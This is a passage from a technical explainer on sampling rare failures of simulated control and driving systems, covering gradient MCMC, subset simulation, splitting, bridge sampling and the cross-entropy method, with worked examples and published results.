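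Smoothing doesn't change how likely failures are relative to one another, because every failing run has Δ = 0 and the normal curve multiplies its density by the same constant. Discarding the safe draws therefore leaves draws from the exact posterior, whatever the value of ε. This holds only if Δ stays at zero inside the failure region. A signed distance that kept changing as a crash got worse would change the failures' relative likelihoods.

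The useful range of ε depends on the problem and on the units of Δ. In the two-corner example, Δ is the amount by which min(|x₁|, x₂) falls short of 3, and about 41% of draws fail at ε = 0.01 and 4% at ε = 0.1. An ε of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1 radians for a pendulum with Δ in radians, and 10 centimetres for a car with Δ in metres. Sinha and colleagues use an exponential barrier instead of a normal curve and tighten it in stages.

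### Three test systems

Delecki and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems, with 1,000 draws per chain. They started several chains from different disturbance sequences, hoping to reach different failure modes.

The first system is a pendulum that a small neural network keeps upright. The disturbance is an external torque at each of 50 time steps, typically much weaker than the motor. Beyond 0.5 radians from vertical, gravity overpowers the motor and the pendulum falls. The experiment used ten chains.

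The second is the car at the crosswalk, with six disturbances per time step and 20 chains. The third is a lunar lander that receives noisy measurements of its rotation rate, horizontal speed and altitude, and estimates its position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time. It fails if it touches down faster than 6 metres per second. The original controller was a lookup table, which has no useful derivatives, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. The lander has several isolated failure modes, and they found a starting point for each of the 30 chains with a separate optimisation. (Reinforcement learning can also supply starting points.)

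The baselines were plain Monte Carlo and Particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that needs no gradients. Particle Gibbs runs many copies of the simulation side by side (1,000 here) and repeatedly replaces unpromising copies with promising ones.

| System | Method | Share of draws that fail | Coverage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Gradient sampler | 98% | 0.75 | 22 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.0002 | 27 |
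| | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.024 | 2 |
| Car | Gradient sampler | 78% | 0.020 | 40 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 | 40 |
| | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.05% | 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
| Lander | Gradient sampler | 16% | 0.21 | 375 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.003 | 810 |
| | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 0.000015 | 13 |

Coverage measures how much of the space of disturbance sequences the sampled failures reach. It is the average score of the points on a grid over that space. A point's score is 1 if a sampled failure lies exactly on it, and decreases with distance to the nearest failure, reaching 0 at one grid spacing or more.

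The gradient sampler produced far more failures than the other methods, and more varied ones. In the most likely car crashes, the pedestrian walks steadily and sensor noise makes the car misjudge the distance or speed. The other methods found only this mode. The gradient sampler also found crashes in which the pedestrian accelerates sideways, including some where the pedestrian walks into a car that has already stopped. An engineer might not blame the car for those crashes, but would want to know that the safety requirement counts them as failures.

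In the lander's most likely failure, the altitude reading is first slightly too low and then much too high, so the lander doesn't increase its thrust at the critical moment. An engineer could act on this, for example by limiting how fast the altitude estimate may change.

### Are the failures in the right proportions?

A high failure rate and wide coverage don't show that the draws follow the posterior. If a sampler spread its draws evenly over all failures, however unlikely, every draw would be a failure and coverage would be wide. Coverage also rises with the number of failures, and the pendulum comparison is between 9,800 failures and about 30.

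Plain Monte Carlo provides a better test. It draws from the disturbance model, so the runs that fail are exact, independent draws from the posterior. If the gradient sampler works correctly, its failures should have the same average log-likelihood. For the pendulum they don't:

| | Mean log-likelihood of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | −18.4 | 3.0 |
| Gradient sampler | −24.7 | 9.6 |

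The gap of 6.2 means that the gradient sampler's failures are typically about 500 times less likely than real ones. With 30 failures, the standard error of the plain Monte Carlo mean is only about 0.5, so chance can't explain the gap. Delecki and colleagues write that the sampler consistently draws from the high-likelihood region. It did find the most likely pendulum failure of any method, but the best of its 9,800 draws will usually be more likely than the best of Monte Carlo's 30.

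The gradient sample's mean log-likelihood may be lower than that of the exact draws because it contains too many falls in the positive direction. In the gradient sample, the mean is −28.1 for positive falls and −17.4 for negative ones, so an overall mean of −24.7 implies that about 68% of the sampled falls are positive. The exact draws have a mean of −18.4, which implies a share of about 10% if the averages for each side are right. If seven of the ten chains settled on the positive side, the share would be very close to 68%. An engineer who took the sample at face value would conclude that most falls are positive, when roughly nine in ten are negative.

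This may not explain all of the spread. The difference between the two sides accounts for a standard deviation of about 5, but the standard deviation within each side is about 8, still much larger than the 3 of the exact draws. Some chains may have spent much of their time in unlikely regions that they hadn't yet left.

### Why separate chains get the weights wrong

A chain that starts near one failure mode tends to stay there. In the example with failures beyond 5, the puck must cross a huge hill to get from one tail to the other. Even at ε = 0.1, this would take a push of 15 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰.

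Gradients don't help a sampler move between separate failure modes. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo loses its advantage over a random walk when the target has many separate modes, because the gradient within one mode contains practically no information about the others.

Running more chains helps find more modes but doesn't show how much probability each mode contains, because the number of chains in a mode depends on where they started. In the lopsided version of the two-corner example, the small square on the right contains 4% of the failure probability. If an engineer starts half the chains on each side, half the sampled failures will come from the square, and longer runs won't change that until a chain crosses. Neal warns that combining runs that are each confined to one mode "is not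 valid". Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, likewise write that weighting the chains equally has no general justification and that the result can depend strongly on the starting points.

The correct weight of a mode is the integral of the posterior density over it. Computing these integrals is much like computing the failure probability p, with one integral for each mode. Yao and colleagues avoid computing them by choosing the weights that make the combined chains best predict held-out data. They accept that the result is not the Bayesian posterior, and argue that prediction is often the better goal. Failure sampling has no data to predict, so this method can't be used there.

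Dawson and Fan prove that gradient-based sampling of failures converges in a number of steps that grows no faster than about d² if the prior's log-density curves downwards more strongly than the cost can curve upwards. With a normal disturbance model, this condition forces the target to have a single peak, so the guarantee excludes the difficult case of several peaks. The condition also fails for the smoothed target above, where the prior has curvature 1 and the smoothing term has curvature 1/ε, which is 10 to 100 for the recommended values of ε.

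Separate chains are still useful for finding which failure modes exist. For the car, the gradient sampler found one in which the pedestrian moves sideways. Plain Monte Carlo, whose draws are exact, should have produced about ten collisions, all due to sensor noise. If so, the sideways-moving pedestrian accounts for at most 26% of collisions with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

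### How much faster is it?

Delecki and colleagues report that the gradient sampler found failures five to ten times faster than the other methods. One can check this by multiplying the failure rate by the number of draws and dividing by the running time:

| System | Gradient sampler, printed | Gradient sampler, recomputed | Plain Monte Carlo, printed | Plain Monte Carlo, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
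| Pendulum | 8.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Car | 7.8 | 6.5 | 0.85 | 0.056 |
| Lander | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

All entries are failures per second. The gradient figures agree within a factor of two, while those for plain Monte Carlo differ by factors of about 5, 15 and 150. The table also lists a maximum log-likelihood of −12.35 for the car's plain Monte Carlo failures, which is lower than their mean of −12.05. For the lander, a failure rate of 0.003% in 30,000 runs is a single failure, but the table gives a maximum that differs from the mean, which requires at least two. The other columns imply that particle Gibbs produced 1.4 failures per second on the car, but the table lists 0.0065. The HTML version contains the same entries, so they are not typesetting errors in one copy.

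A possible explanation is that plain Monte Carlo ran for longer than the text describes. Multiplying its printed rate by its printed time gives between 130 and 155 failures on each of the three systems, as if the experimenters had collected a similar number every time. The gradient sampler is faster than plain Monte Carlo either way, by a factor of 2.4 to 9 using the printed rates and 30 to 190 using the recomputed ones.

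But failures per second overstates how well a Markov chain performs. Successive draws resemble one another, so 9,800 of them contain less information than 9,800 independent failures, and the results don't show how much less. In the 22 minutes that the gradient sampler took on the pendulum, plain Monte Carlo would have produced about 330 independent failures by the recomputed rate, with both directions in the right proportion. That is enough for most purposes. On the lander, 375 minutes of plain Monte Carlo would have produced only about 26. The case for gradients gets stronger as failures get rarer, and none of these three systems fails as rarely as a well-tested aircraft or car should.

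Unlike plain Monte Carlo, the gradient sampler doesn't estimate the failure probability p. The share of its draws that fail equals p/Z, where Z is the normalising constant of the smoothed target, which the sampler doesn't compute. For the same system, this share changes with ε. The 98% for the pendulum and 16% for the lander therefore don't show which is safer.

### What the simulator has to provide

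The method needs a simulator that software can differentiate from end to end, including the controller. Many simulators don't allow this. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) extend Dawson and Fan's earlier work to robots that steer by camera. They could not use CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, so they wrote their own simulator and image renderer.

Even when the derivatives exist, they may be of little use. Velocities jump when rigid objects collide, and an object in a camera image can suddenly disappear behind another. A controller can contain jumps too. If a driving rule reacts only to pedestrians who are already in the road, the program takes one branch before a pedestrian steps off the kerb and another afterwards. Automatic differentiation follows the branch the program took, so the gradient leaves out what would happen if the pedestrian stepped out slightly earlier.

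Dawson and colleagues measured how much gradients contribute by running the same algorithm with and without them. The algorithm alternates between sampling failures and repairing the controller. The gradient-based sampler converged in as few as half the iterations. On problems without cameras, including a drone formation with 1,280 uncertain wind values, it also led to repaired controllers that failed less often. With cameras, the advantage was smaller and appeared only on some tasks. Bad gradients caused large jumps there, but the Metropolis step could reject them. Poor gradients therefore slow the sampler, but it still samples correctly if it runs for long enough.

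The gradients also have to be quick to compute, because each draw of the No-U-Turn Sampler requires a series of simulator runs with derivatives. In the experiments of Delecki and colleagues, a draw took 11 times as long as a plain run for the pendulum, 13 times for the car and 29 times for the lander. The commercial truck simulator takes 47 seconds per run, so at these ratios one draw would take between 9 and 23 minutes, if the planning software could be differentiated at all. For systems like this, Delecki and colleagues suggest a surrogate, a fast differentiable model trained to imitate the simulator. An engineer would then have to rerun the surrogate's failures in the real simulator to see which ones still occur.

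Finally, the distance to failure has to change when the disturbances change, as the closest distance between car and pedestrian usually does. For a requirement such as "the perception system must detect the pedestrian", the natural measure is yes or no, which again has no gradient. The engineer would need to use a continuous quantity instead, such as the detector's confidence score, and define Δ so that it reaches zero exactly when detection fails. Otherwise, the sampler would count safe runs as failures if Δ reached zero too early, or produce too few of the real failures in which Δ stayed positive.

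## Reaching rare failures in stages

The gradient sampler produces failures but doesn't estimate the failure probability p, and its separate chains don't show how much probability each failure mode contains. One can estimate both by starting from the disturbance model, moving a population of samples towards failure in stages, and recording how much probability remains after each stage.

In the two-corner example, about one draw in 274,000 reaches robustness 0, but one in ten reaches 2.24 or less. Of those, one in ten reaches 1.53 or less. For any thresholds r₁ > r₂ > … > r_L > 0,

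p = P(r ≤ r₁) × P(r ≤ r₂ | r ≤ r₁) × … × P(r ≤ 0 | r ≤ r_L).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting. These are the exact thresholds for steps of 10%:

| Stage | Robustness at most | Share of the previous stage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure | 0 | 0.364 | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ |

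Plain Monte Carlo can estimate the first factor. The second requires draws from the disturbance model conditioned on r ≤ 2.24, the third on r ≤ 1.53, and so on. MCMC can generate these draws. Some samples from each stage are already at or below the next threshold, so they make good starting points.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed *subset simulation* to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives a step-by-step introduction. With 1,000 samples per stage, it works as follows:

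1. Draw 1,000 disturbance sequences from the disturbance model and run the simulator on each.
2. Sort the runs by robustness and place the threshold so that the worst 100 lie beyond it.
3. Keep those 100 sequences and discard the rest.
4. Start a Markov chain at each of the 100 and take nine steps, rejecting any candidate that falls short of the threshold. This brings the population back to 1,000.
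5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least 10% of the population are failures.
6. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold by the share of failures in the last population.

The algorithm sets the thresholds as it runs. In the two-corner example, about 3.6% of the population beyond the fourth threshold fails, so the algorithm sets a fifth. Beyond the fifth, about 36.4% fails, and the algorithm stops.

When independent estimates have small errors, the squared relative error of their product is approximately the sum of their squared relative errors. A stage with true share p_k and N independent samples contributes (1 − p_k)/(p_k N) to this sum. With N = 1,000, each of the five 10% stages contributes 0.009 and the last contributes 0.0017. The total is 0.047, so the relative error is about 22%. The first population takes 1,000 runs, and each of the other five takes 900 because it keeps 100 sequences from the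 one before. The total is 5,500 runs, compared with about 5.9 million for plain Monte Carlo at the same precision. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds a run, this takes about three days instead of nearly nine years.

Keeping a larger share makes each stage easier but requires more stages. If every stage keeps a share ρ and simulates a completely new population, the number of runs multiplied by the squared relative error is about

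(ln p)² × (1 − ρ) / (ρ (ln ρ)²).

The number of samples needed is smallest near ρ = 0.2. A share of 0.1 requires 10% more than the minimum, 0.3 requires 4% more, and 0.01 requires three times as many. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) accordingly recommends values between 0.1 and 0.3. Stages help so much with rare events because the number of samples grows in proportion to (ln p)². Going from p = 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ therefore requires 4 times as many samples, compared with 100,000 times as many for plain Monte Carlo.

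Zuev tested the method on a failure of probability 10⁻¹⁰, in which the sum of two standard normal inputs exceeds 9. With nine thresholds and 9,100 runs, the estimate was 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula for independent samples gives a standard error of about 30%, so this estimate is off by roughly two standard deviations. But successive points of a Markov chain aren't independent, so errors this large should be more common than the formula implies.

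### The cost of correlated samples

With many disturbances, the ordinary Metropolis algorithm rejects nearly every candidate, so its points are highly correlated, as *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes. Au and Beck's modified version accepts or rejects the change to each disturbance separately, using only the disturbance model. It then runs the simulator once on the combined candidate and accepts the candidate if it lies beyond the threshold. With steps of one standard deviation, about 70% of the 600 numbers in a crosswalk sequence would change before this check. The modified version requires disturbances that are independent or can be transformed to be independent.

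Even so, the candidate often does not reach the threshold, and the chain stays where it is. Zuev recommends a step size at which 30% to 50% of candidates pass the check.

The standard correction multiplies the squared relative error of each MCMC stage by 1 + γ, with

γ = 2 Σ (1 − j/n) c_j, summed over j = 1, …, n − 1.

Here n is the length of each chain, which is 10 in this example, and c_j is the correlation between whether one point passes the next threshold and whether the point j steps later does. If this correlation is 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and so on, the error in the two-corner example rises from 22% to 33%. If it is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and so on, the error rises to 46%. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) notes that the correlations and the adaptive thresholds also bias the estimate, but the bias is of order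 1/N, which is negligible next to the random error.

Because the population starts as a sample from the disturbance model, each failure mode should end up with roughly its correct share of the population. Later stages can't do much to correct a wrong share, because few chains cross from one mode to another. In the two-corner example, with 100 survivors per stage, small random changes in the left corner's share add up to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points over the whole run. One run might find 40% of the failures on the left and another 60%. This is much better than letting the share depend on where someone chose to start the chains, but a mode with only 1% of the probability could easily die out.

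The search can also miss a failure mode because the runs near it look safe at first. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) points out that the standard algorithm assumes the regions beyond successive thresholds approach the true failure region continuously. If a small pocket of failures lies among runs with high robustness, the first threshold will probably discard the runs around it.

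### Splitting on a real driving system

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* uses the same product but typically discards fewer samples at a time. For example, it might remove the safest 10% of the samples, replace them with copies of the rest, and move the copies by MCMC. Each stage then contributes a factor of 0.9 to the product, and the two-corner example takes about 119 stages.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system for motorways, which more than 4,500 vehicles used at the time. They connected its software, from the camera's neural networks to the planner, to the CARLA driving simulator. OpenPilot's modules normally exchange messages in no fixed order, so they also had to make the modules run in sequence, on the simulator's clock.

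In the scenario, OpenPilot drives among five other vehicles on a kilometre of motorway for up to ten seconds. The disturbance is a list of 426 numbers: 4 for the weather, 18 for the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and 404 for the other drivers' behaviour. The 404 are the last-layer weights of a neural network that imitates human drivers, so each draw gives the surrounding traffic a slightly different driving style. Robustness is the shortest time to collision during the run, where time to collision is how long OpenPilot's vehicle and another would take to collide if both kept their current velocity. A run fails if robustness is below 0.1 seconds, so failures include some extreme near misses.

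OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 runs, which is one failure in 1,250 miles at 20 metres per second. The reference sample of about 160,000 plain Monte Carlo runs should contain around 16 failures, so the estimated failure rate has a relative error of about 25%. The rate also depends on the assumed weather and traffic. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot used radar. The simulation also left out the system that disengages when the driver stops paying attention.

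Norden and colleagues started splitting with 450 samples and repeated it seven times. For the 0.1-second threshold, its variance was about ten times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo was better. This is close to what theory predicts. If every copied sample makes ten MCMC moves and the moves work perfectly, splitting breaks even near p = 0.003. (The paper's headline saving of two orders of magnitude comes from fitting a neural density model to the failures and using it as a proposal.)

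The failures formed four clusters, each combining either low sun or rain with either a small or large difference in speed between vehicles. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner didn't account for this uncertainty. It used the average estimate, which had shifted far forward, and accelerated into the other car. Separate tests of the vision system and the planner would probably have missed this failure, since neither failed badly on its own.

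### Restarting a run partway

If a simulator can save its state, splitting doesn't need MCMC. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) copy a surviving run up to the moment it crosses the threshold, then simulate the rest again with fresh noise. The copy has already crossed the threshold, so it never has to be rejected. This method suits failures that build up over time, such as a series of small perception errors.

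They tested a lane-change controller that receives simulated lidar errors, using four traffic rules written in temporal logic. Each of five repetitions started with 250 runs and discarded 25 per stage:

| Rule | Reference probability | Splitting, mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 ± 0.0062 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 ± 0.0021 |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 ± 0.0034 |
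| Don't pass traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 ± 0.0018 |

The averages for the first three rules are close to the reference values, but the spread of individual estimates is about as large as the probabilities themselves. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with 250 runs of plain Monte Carlo, which found no violations of the last three rules. But splitting used more runs, since reaching a probability of 0.002 takes about 59 stages, or some 1,700 full and partial runs. With 1,700 full runs, plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of 54% on the braking rule, about half the spread of the splitting estimates.

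For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate was seven times too high, although the reference value is itself uncertain because it rests on only about five violations in 100,000 runs. The method was also sensitive to the number of runs discarded per stage. When that number was too high or too low, all runs often ended up with the same robustness, so the algorithm could not choose which to keep.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* uses fixed thresholds instead, so that each can mark a recognisable step such as degraded service or a missed recovery deadline. An engineer can see from the factors in the product where a system is most vulnerable. At each level, the algorithm keeps restarting runs until enough of them have reached the next level, so difficult transitions get more computing time. If the real simulator can't restart from a saved state, a generative model trained on its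 output can replace it, but the model's errors then affect the estimate.

### From hard thresholds to bridges

Subset simulation rejects every candidate on the wrong side of a threshold, so the simulator's gradients can't guide it there. Sinha and colleagues replace the thresholds with a series of smooth targets that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can follow. They call the method *neural bridge sampling*. With robustness r(x) and failure at r ≤ 0, the k-th target is

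ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k max(r(x), 0)).

At β = 0 this is the disturbance model. As β grows, safe runs lose density, with the safest losing the most, while failures keep their full density. A run with robustness 1 keeps 37% of its density at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 10.

The normalising constant Z_k of each target is the total weight that remains. Z₀ is 1, and in the last target the share of draws that fail is p/Z_K. So

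p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures in the last population).

The algorithm chooses each β from the samples it already has, so the choice needs no new runs. Raising β to a new value β′ multiplies the weight of each sample by w(x) = exp(−(β′ − β) max(r(x), 0)). The average of w over the population estimates the fraction of the total weight that would remain. The algorithm picks the largest β′ for which this average is at least 0.3, but makes the final step smaller to avoid overshooting the desired share of failures. It then resamples the population in proportion to w and moves every sample with eight steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

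The average of w is only a rough estimate of Z_k/Z_{k−1}, because it uses samples from one of the two distributions. Once the new samples are available, *bridge sampling* uses both sets. It relies on an intermediate density, √(ρ_{k−1} ρ_k), whose normalising constant cancels:

Z_k/Z_{k−1} = (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over samples from stage k − 1) / (average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over samples from stage k).

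This works well if the two distributions overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient G measures the overlap as the integral of the square root of the product of the two normalised densities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap.

More stages would increase the overlap but take more runs. At each stage, Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalizing flow, a neural network that invertibly transforms the samples into something close to a standard normal distribution. If the flows for two neighbouring stages both succeed, the transformed distributions nearly coincide. An invertible transformation leaves normalizing constants unchanged as long as the density includes a correction for how much the transformation stretches space. The transformed space's simpler shape also makes it easier for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to explore.

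Lipkis and Agogino use the limit of infinitely many small steps, known as path sampling. With d(x) for the distance to failure, which is zero for failing runs,

ln p = −∫ E_β[d(x)] dβ, for β from 0 to infinity,

where E_β is the average over the target with tilt β. They estimate the integral by running a Markov chain at each of many random values of β, starting from a failure found by reinforcement learning. Their test was a drone whose altitude drifts at random, with a failure probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹². With 10 million runs, the estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of ln p were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average.

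### Error and efficiency

Sinha and colleagues prove that for large populations and well-mixed chains, the squared relative error of the estimate is at most about

2KD/N,

where K is the number of stages, N is the population size and D is an upper limit on 1/G² for neighbouring stages. The rule for choosing β keeps D small. Since w lies between 0 and 1, its square root is at least as large as w, and it follows that G² is at least the average of w. Without the flows, D is therefore at most 1/0.3. For the two-corner example, with 11 stages and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.073, or a relative error of 27%.

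The number of stages grows like log(1/p). Both the number of runs and the squared error are proportional to it, so their product grows like (log p)². For plain Monte Carlo this product is 1/p, which makes the gain in efficiency of order

1/(p (log p)²).

This leaves out constant factors. In the two-corner example, the formula gives a gain of about 1,750, but the measured gain was nearly 500, since 111,000 runs gave the precision that plain Monte Carlo would need 54 million runs to reach. The comparison also counts a run with gradients as one run, although computing gradients takes extra time.

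### Six test problems

The first test problem is the two-corner example, and the second is MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Other researchers had formally verified a neural network controller for MountainCar, proving that it earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a certain interval if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is a case the proof does not cover. They found that the reward was 90 or below with a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

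Two more problems compare designs for a rocket that has to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, described by 100 random numbers. Rocket 1 has stronger correcting thrusters, and Rocket 2 can carry more payload. Neither design met the goal of a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. Rocket 1 failed with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and Rocket 2 with 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

In the last two problems, neural networks drive a simulated racing car from images, on tracks generated from 24 random numbers. AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer have almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer is more than twice as likely to get a reward below 150. The probabilities are about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. The renderer doesn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a fitted surrogate model.

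All methods were allowed the same number of runs on a given problem, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table gives relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square roots of the published mean-square errors. The errors for the racing agents exclude any bias because the reference values were uncertain.

| Problem | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
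|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-corner example | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling has the lowest error on all six problems. On MountainCar, splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the irregular shape of the failure region. But plain Monte Carlo was probably lucky. A trial of 101,000 runs should contain only 1.6 failures on average, so theory predicts an error of 79%, compared with the observed 49%. Splitting was probably about as bad as plain Monte Carlo on this problem.

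With independent samples, splitting at these budgets would have an error of 11% or 12% on all six problems. It came close to this on the two-corner example and Rocket 2, but its errors on MountainCar and the racing agents were six to nine times larger. Since the squared error is inversely proportional to the population size, matching the theoretical error on MountainCar would take a population about 40 times as large. Even neural bridge sampling exceeded the 27% error bound on these three problems, so its chains probably didn't mix well either.

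A single run may not reveal this. Sinha and colleagues note that one run of the algorithm is enough to estimate every quantity in their error formula, but the formula assumes good mixing. Repeating the whole procedure from new random starts and comparing the answers is a safer check, though it takes several times as much computation.

### Stages without Markov chains

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about published methods, people who test driving systems in industry also named the high dimension of scenario spaces as a key limitation. They said they already use techniques like subset simulation and MCMC.

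Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, keep the stages but replace the chains with importance sampling. At each stage, they draw from many normal distributions centred on points beyond the last threshold, lower the threshold, and refit each distribution's centre and spread to the samples that pass. Each sample's weight is its density under the disturbance model divided by the average of all the normal densities at that point, so a sample that one distribution would rarely produce doesn't get an enormous weight if another distribution covers it well. The final estimate also reuses samples from all earlier stages.

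The method has no chain that can get stuck, and its many centres make it less likely to settle on one failure mode, a weakness of earlier methods that adapted a single distribution. Helal and Elvira report more accurate estimates from fewer samples than competing methods on benchmark problems from structural reliability. But as the number of inputs grows, the importance weights become very uneven and the spread of a normal distribution gets harder to fit. Helal and Elvira limit this by adjusting the fitted spread gradually. They count more than 20 inputs as high-dimensional, while the crosswalk scenario has 600.

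## Learning a distribution that produces failures

Subset simulation and splitting end with a population of failures, and an engineer who wants more has to run the chains for longer. Alternatively, the engineer can use the simulator runs to fit a distribution that produces failures, then draw from it as often as needed. The draws are independent, so no chain can get stuck. If the fitted distribution has a computable density, it can also serve as the proposal in importance sampling to estimate the failure probability p. It is hard to find a family of distributions that is flexible enough to resemble the failure distribution but can still be fitted from a limited number of runs.

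### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* is the standard way to do this. It starts with a proposal q(x) that has adjustable parameters, such as the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The best parameters are those that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal, which is the same as maximising

E[log q(x) | failure].

For a normal distribution, the solution is simple: copy the mean and covariance of the failures. But there are no failures at the start, so the method works towards them in rounds:

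1. Draw disturbance sequences from the current proposal (the disturbance model in the first round) and run the simulator on each.
2. Set a threshold so that the 10% of runs with the lowest robustness are at or below it, but never set it beyond failure.
3. Give each of these runs the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Fit a new proposal to the weighted runs.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure. Then draw a final sample and compute the importance sampling estimate of p.

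Like subset simulation, this method lowers the threshold in stages, but it refits the proposal at each stage instead of running Markov chains. Without the weights in step 3, each round would fit the failures that the previous proposal happened to produce, and the proposal would drift away from the failures that occur in operation.

### One normal distribution or two

In the two-corner example, with unlimited samples, the method would converge to a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the failures. The mean, (0, 3.28), lies between the corners. The standard deviation is 3.29 in x₁, because the failures are in both corners, and 0.27 in x₂.

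| Proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.0004% | 27 million |
| One normal, spread fixed at 1 | 0.17% | 160,000 |
| One normal, fitted spread | 31% | No finite number |
| Two normals, spread fixed at 1 | 37% | 1,800 |
| Two normals, fitted spread | 73% | No finite number |

A single normal distribution with its spread fixed at 1 is centred between the two corners and rarely produces samples in either. Using two such distributions, one centred in each corner at (±3.28, 3.28), requires about 1/90 as many draws.

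Fitting the spread as well produces many more failures, but it makes the variance of the estimate infinite. The fitted distributions are so narrow that, far out in a corner, their density falls much faster than that of the disturbance model. A draw from there is extremely rare and has an enormous weight. This problem can arise whenever a normal proposal has less than half the variance of a normal disturbance model in some direction. Most estimates would look fine but be slightly too low, and very occasionally one would be far too high. A high share of failures is therefore a poor guide to how well a proposal estimates p.

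A single stretched normal distribution still produces failures in two dimensions, but this stops working when there are many disturbances. Suppose a pendulum receives 100 independent standard normal torques and falls if their sum is above 30 or below −30, which has a probability of 0.27%. Among the failures, each torque has a mean of zero and a variance of 1.10, only slightly above the usual 1. A normal proposal with independent torques that copies these values would fail in 0.42% of draws, hardly better than plain Monte Carlo. It misses the correlations between torques, which tend to push in the same direction when the pendulum falls. A full covariance matrix would include these correlations, but it has 5,050 separate entries to estimate for 100 disturbances and about 720,000 for 1,200.

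In a mixture of two normal distributions with independent torques, one favoring each direction, 61% of draws would be failures. So a mixture can work well if the engineer correctly guesses the number of failure modes and the fit puts one component in each.

### Cross-entropy on a motorway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a complete driving system, in which a neural network steers from rendered camera images. The other vehicles imitate drivers in traffic videos collected by the US Department of Transportation. To get a range of driving styles, the researchers trained several imitation networks and fitted a normal distribution to their weights. A disturbance sequence is a set of weights drawn from this distribution, along with the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. Robustness is the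 shortest time to collision. Norden and colleagues later used the same kind of traffic model in their OpenPilot test.

With so many disturbances, the basic method is unstable, so O'Kelly and colleagues modified it. They restricted the parameters the search could alter and computed the weights on a logarithmic scale. Each refit combined the new samples with the previous proposal, so one unlucky round could not ruin the search. For the final estimate, they used the proposal from the round with the lowest threshold, which consistently worked better than the last one.

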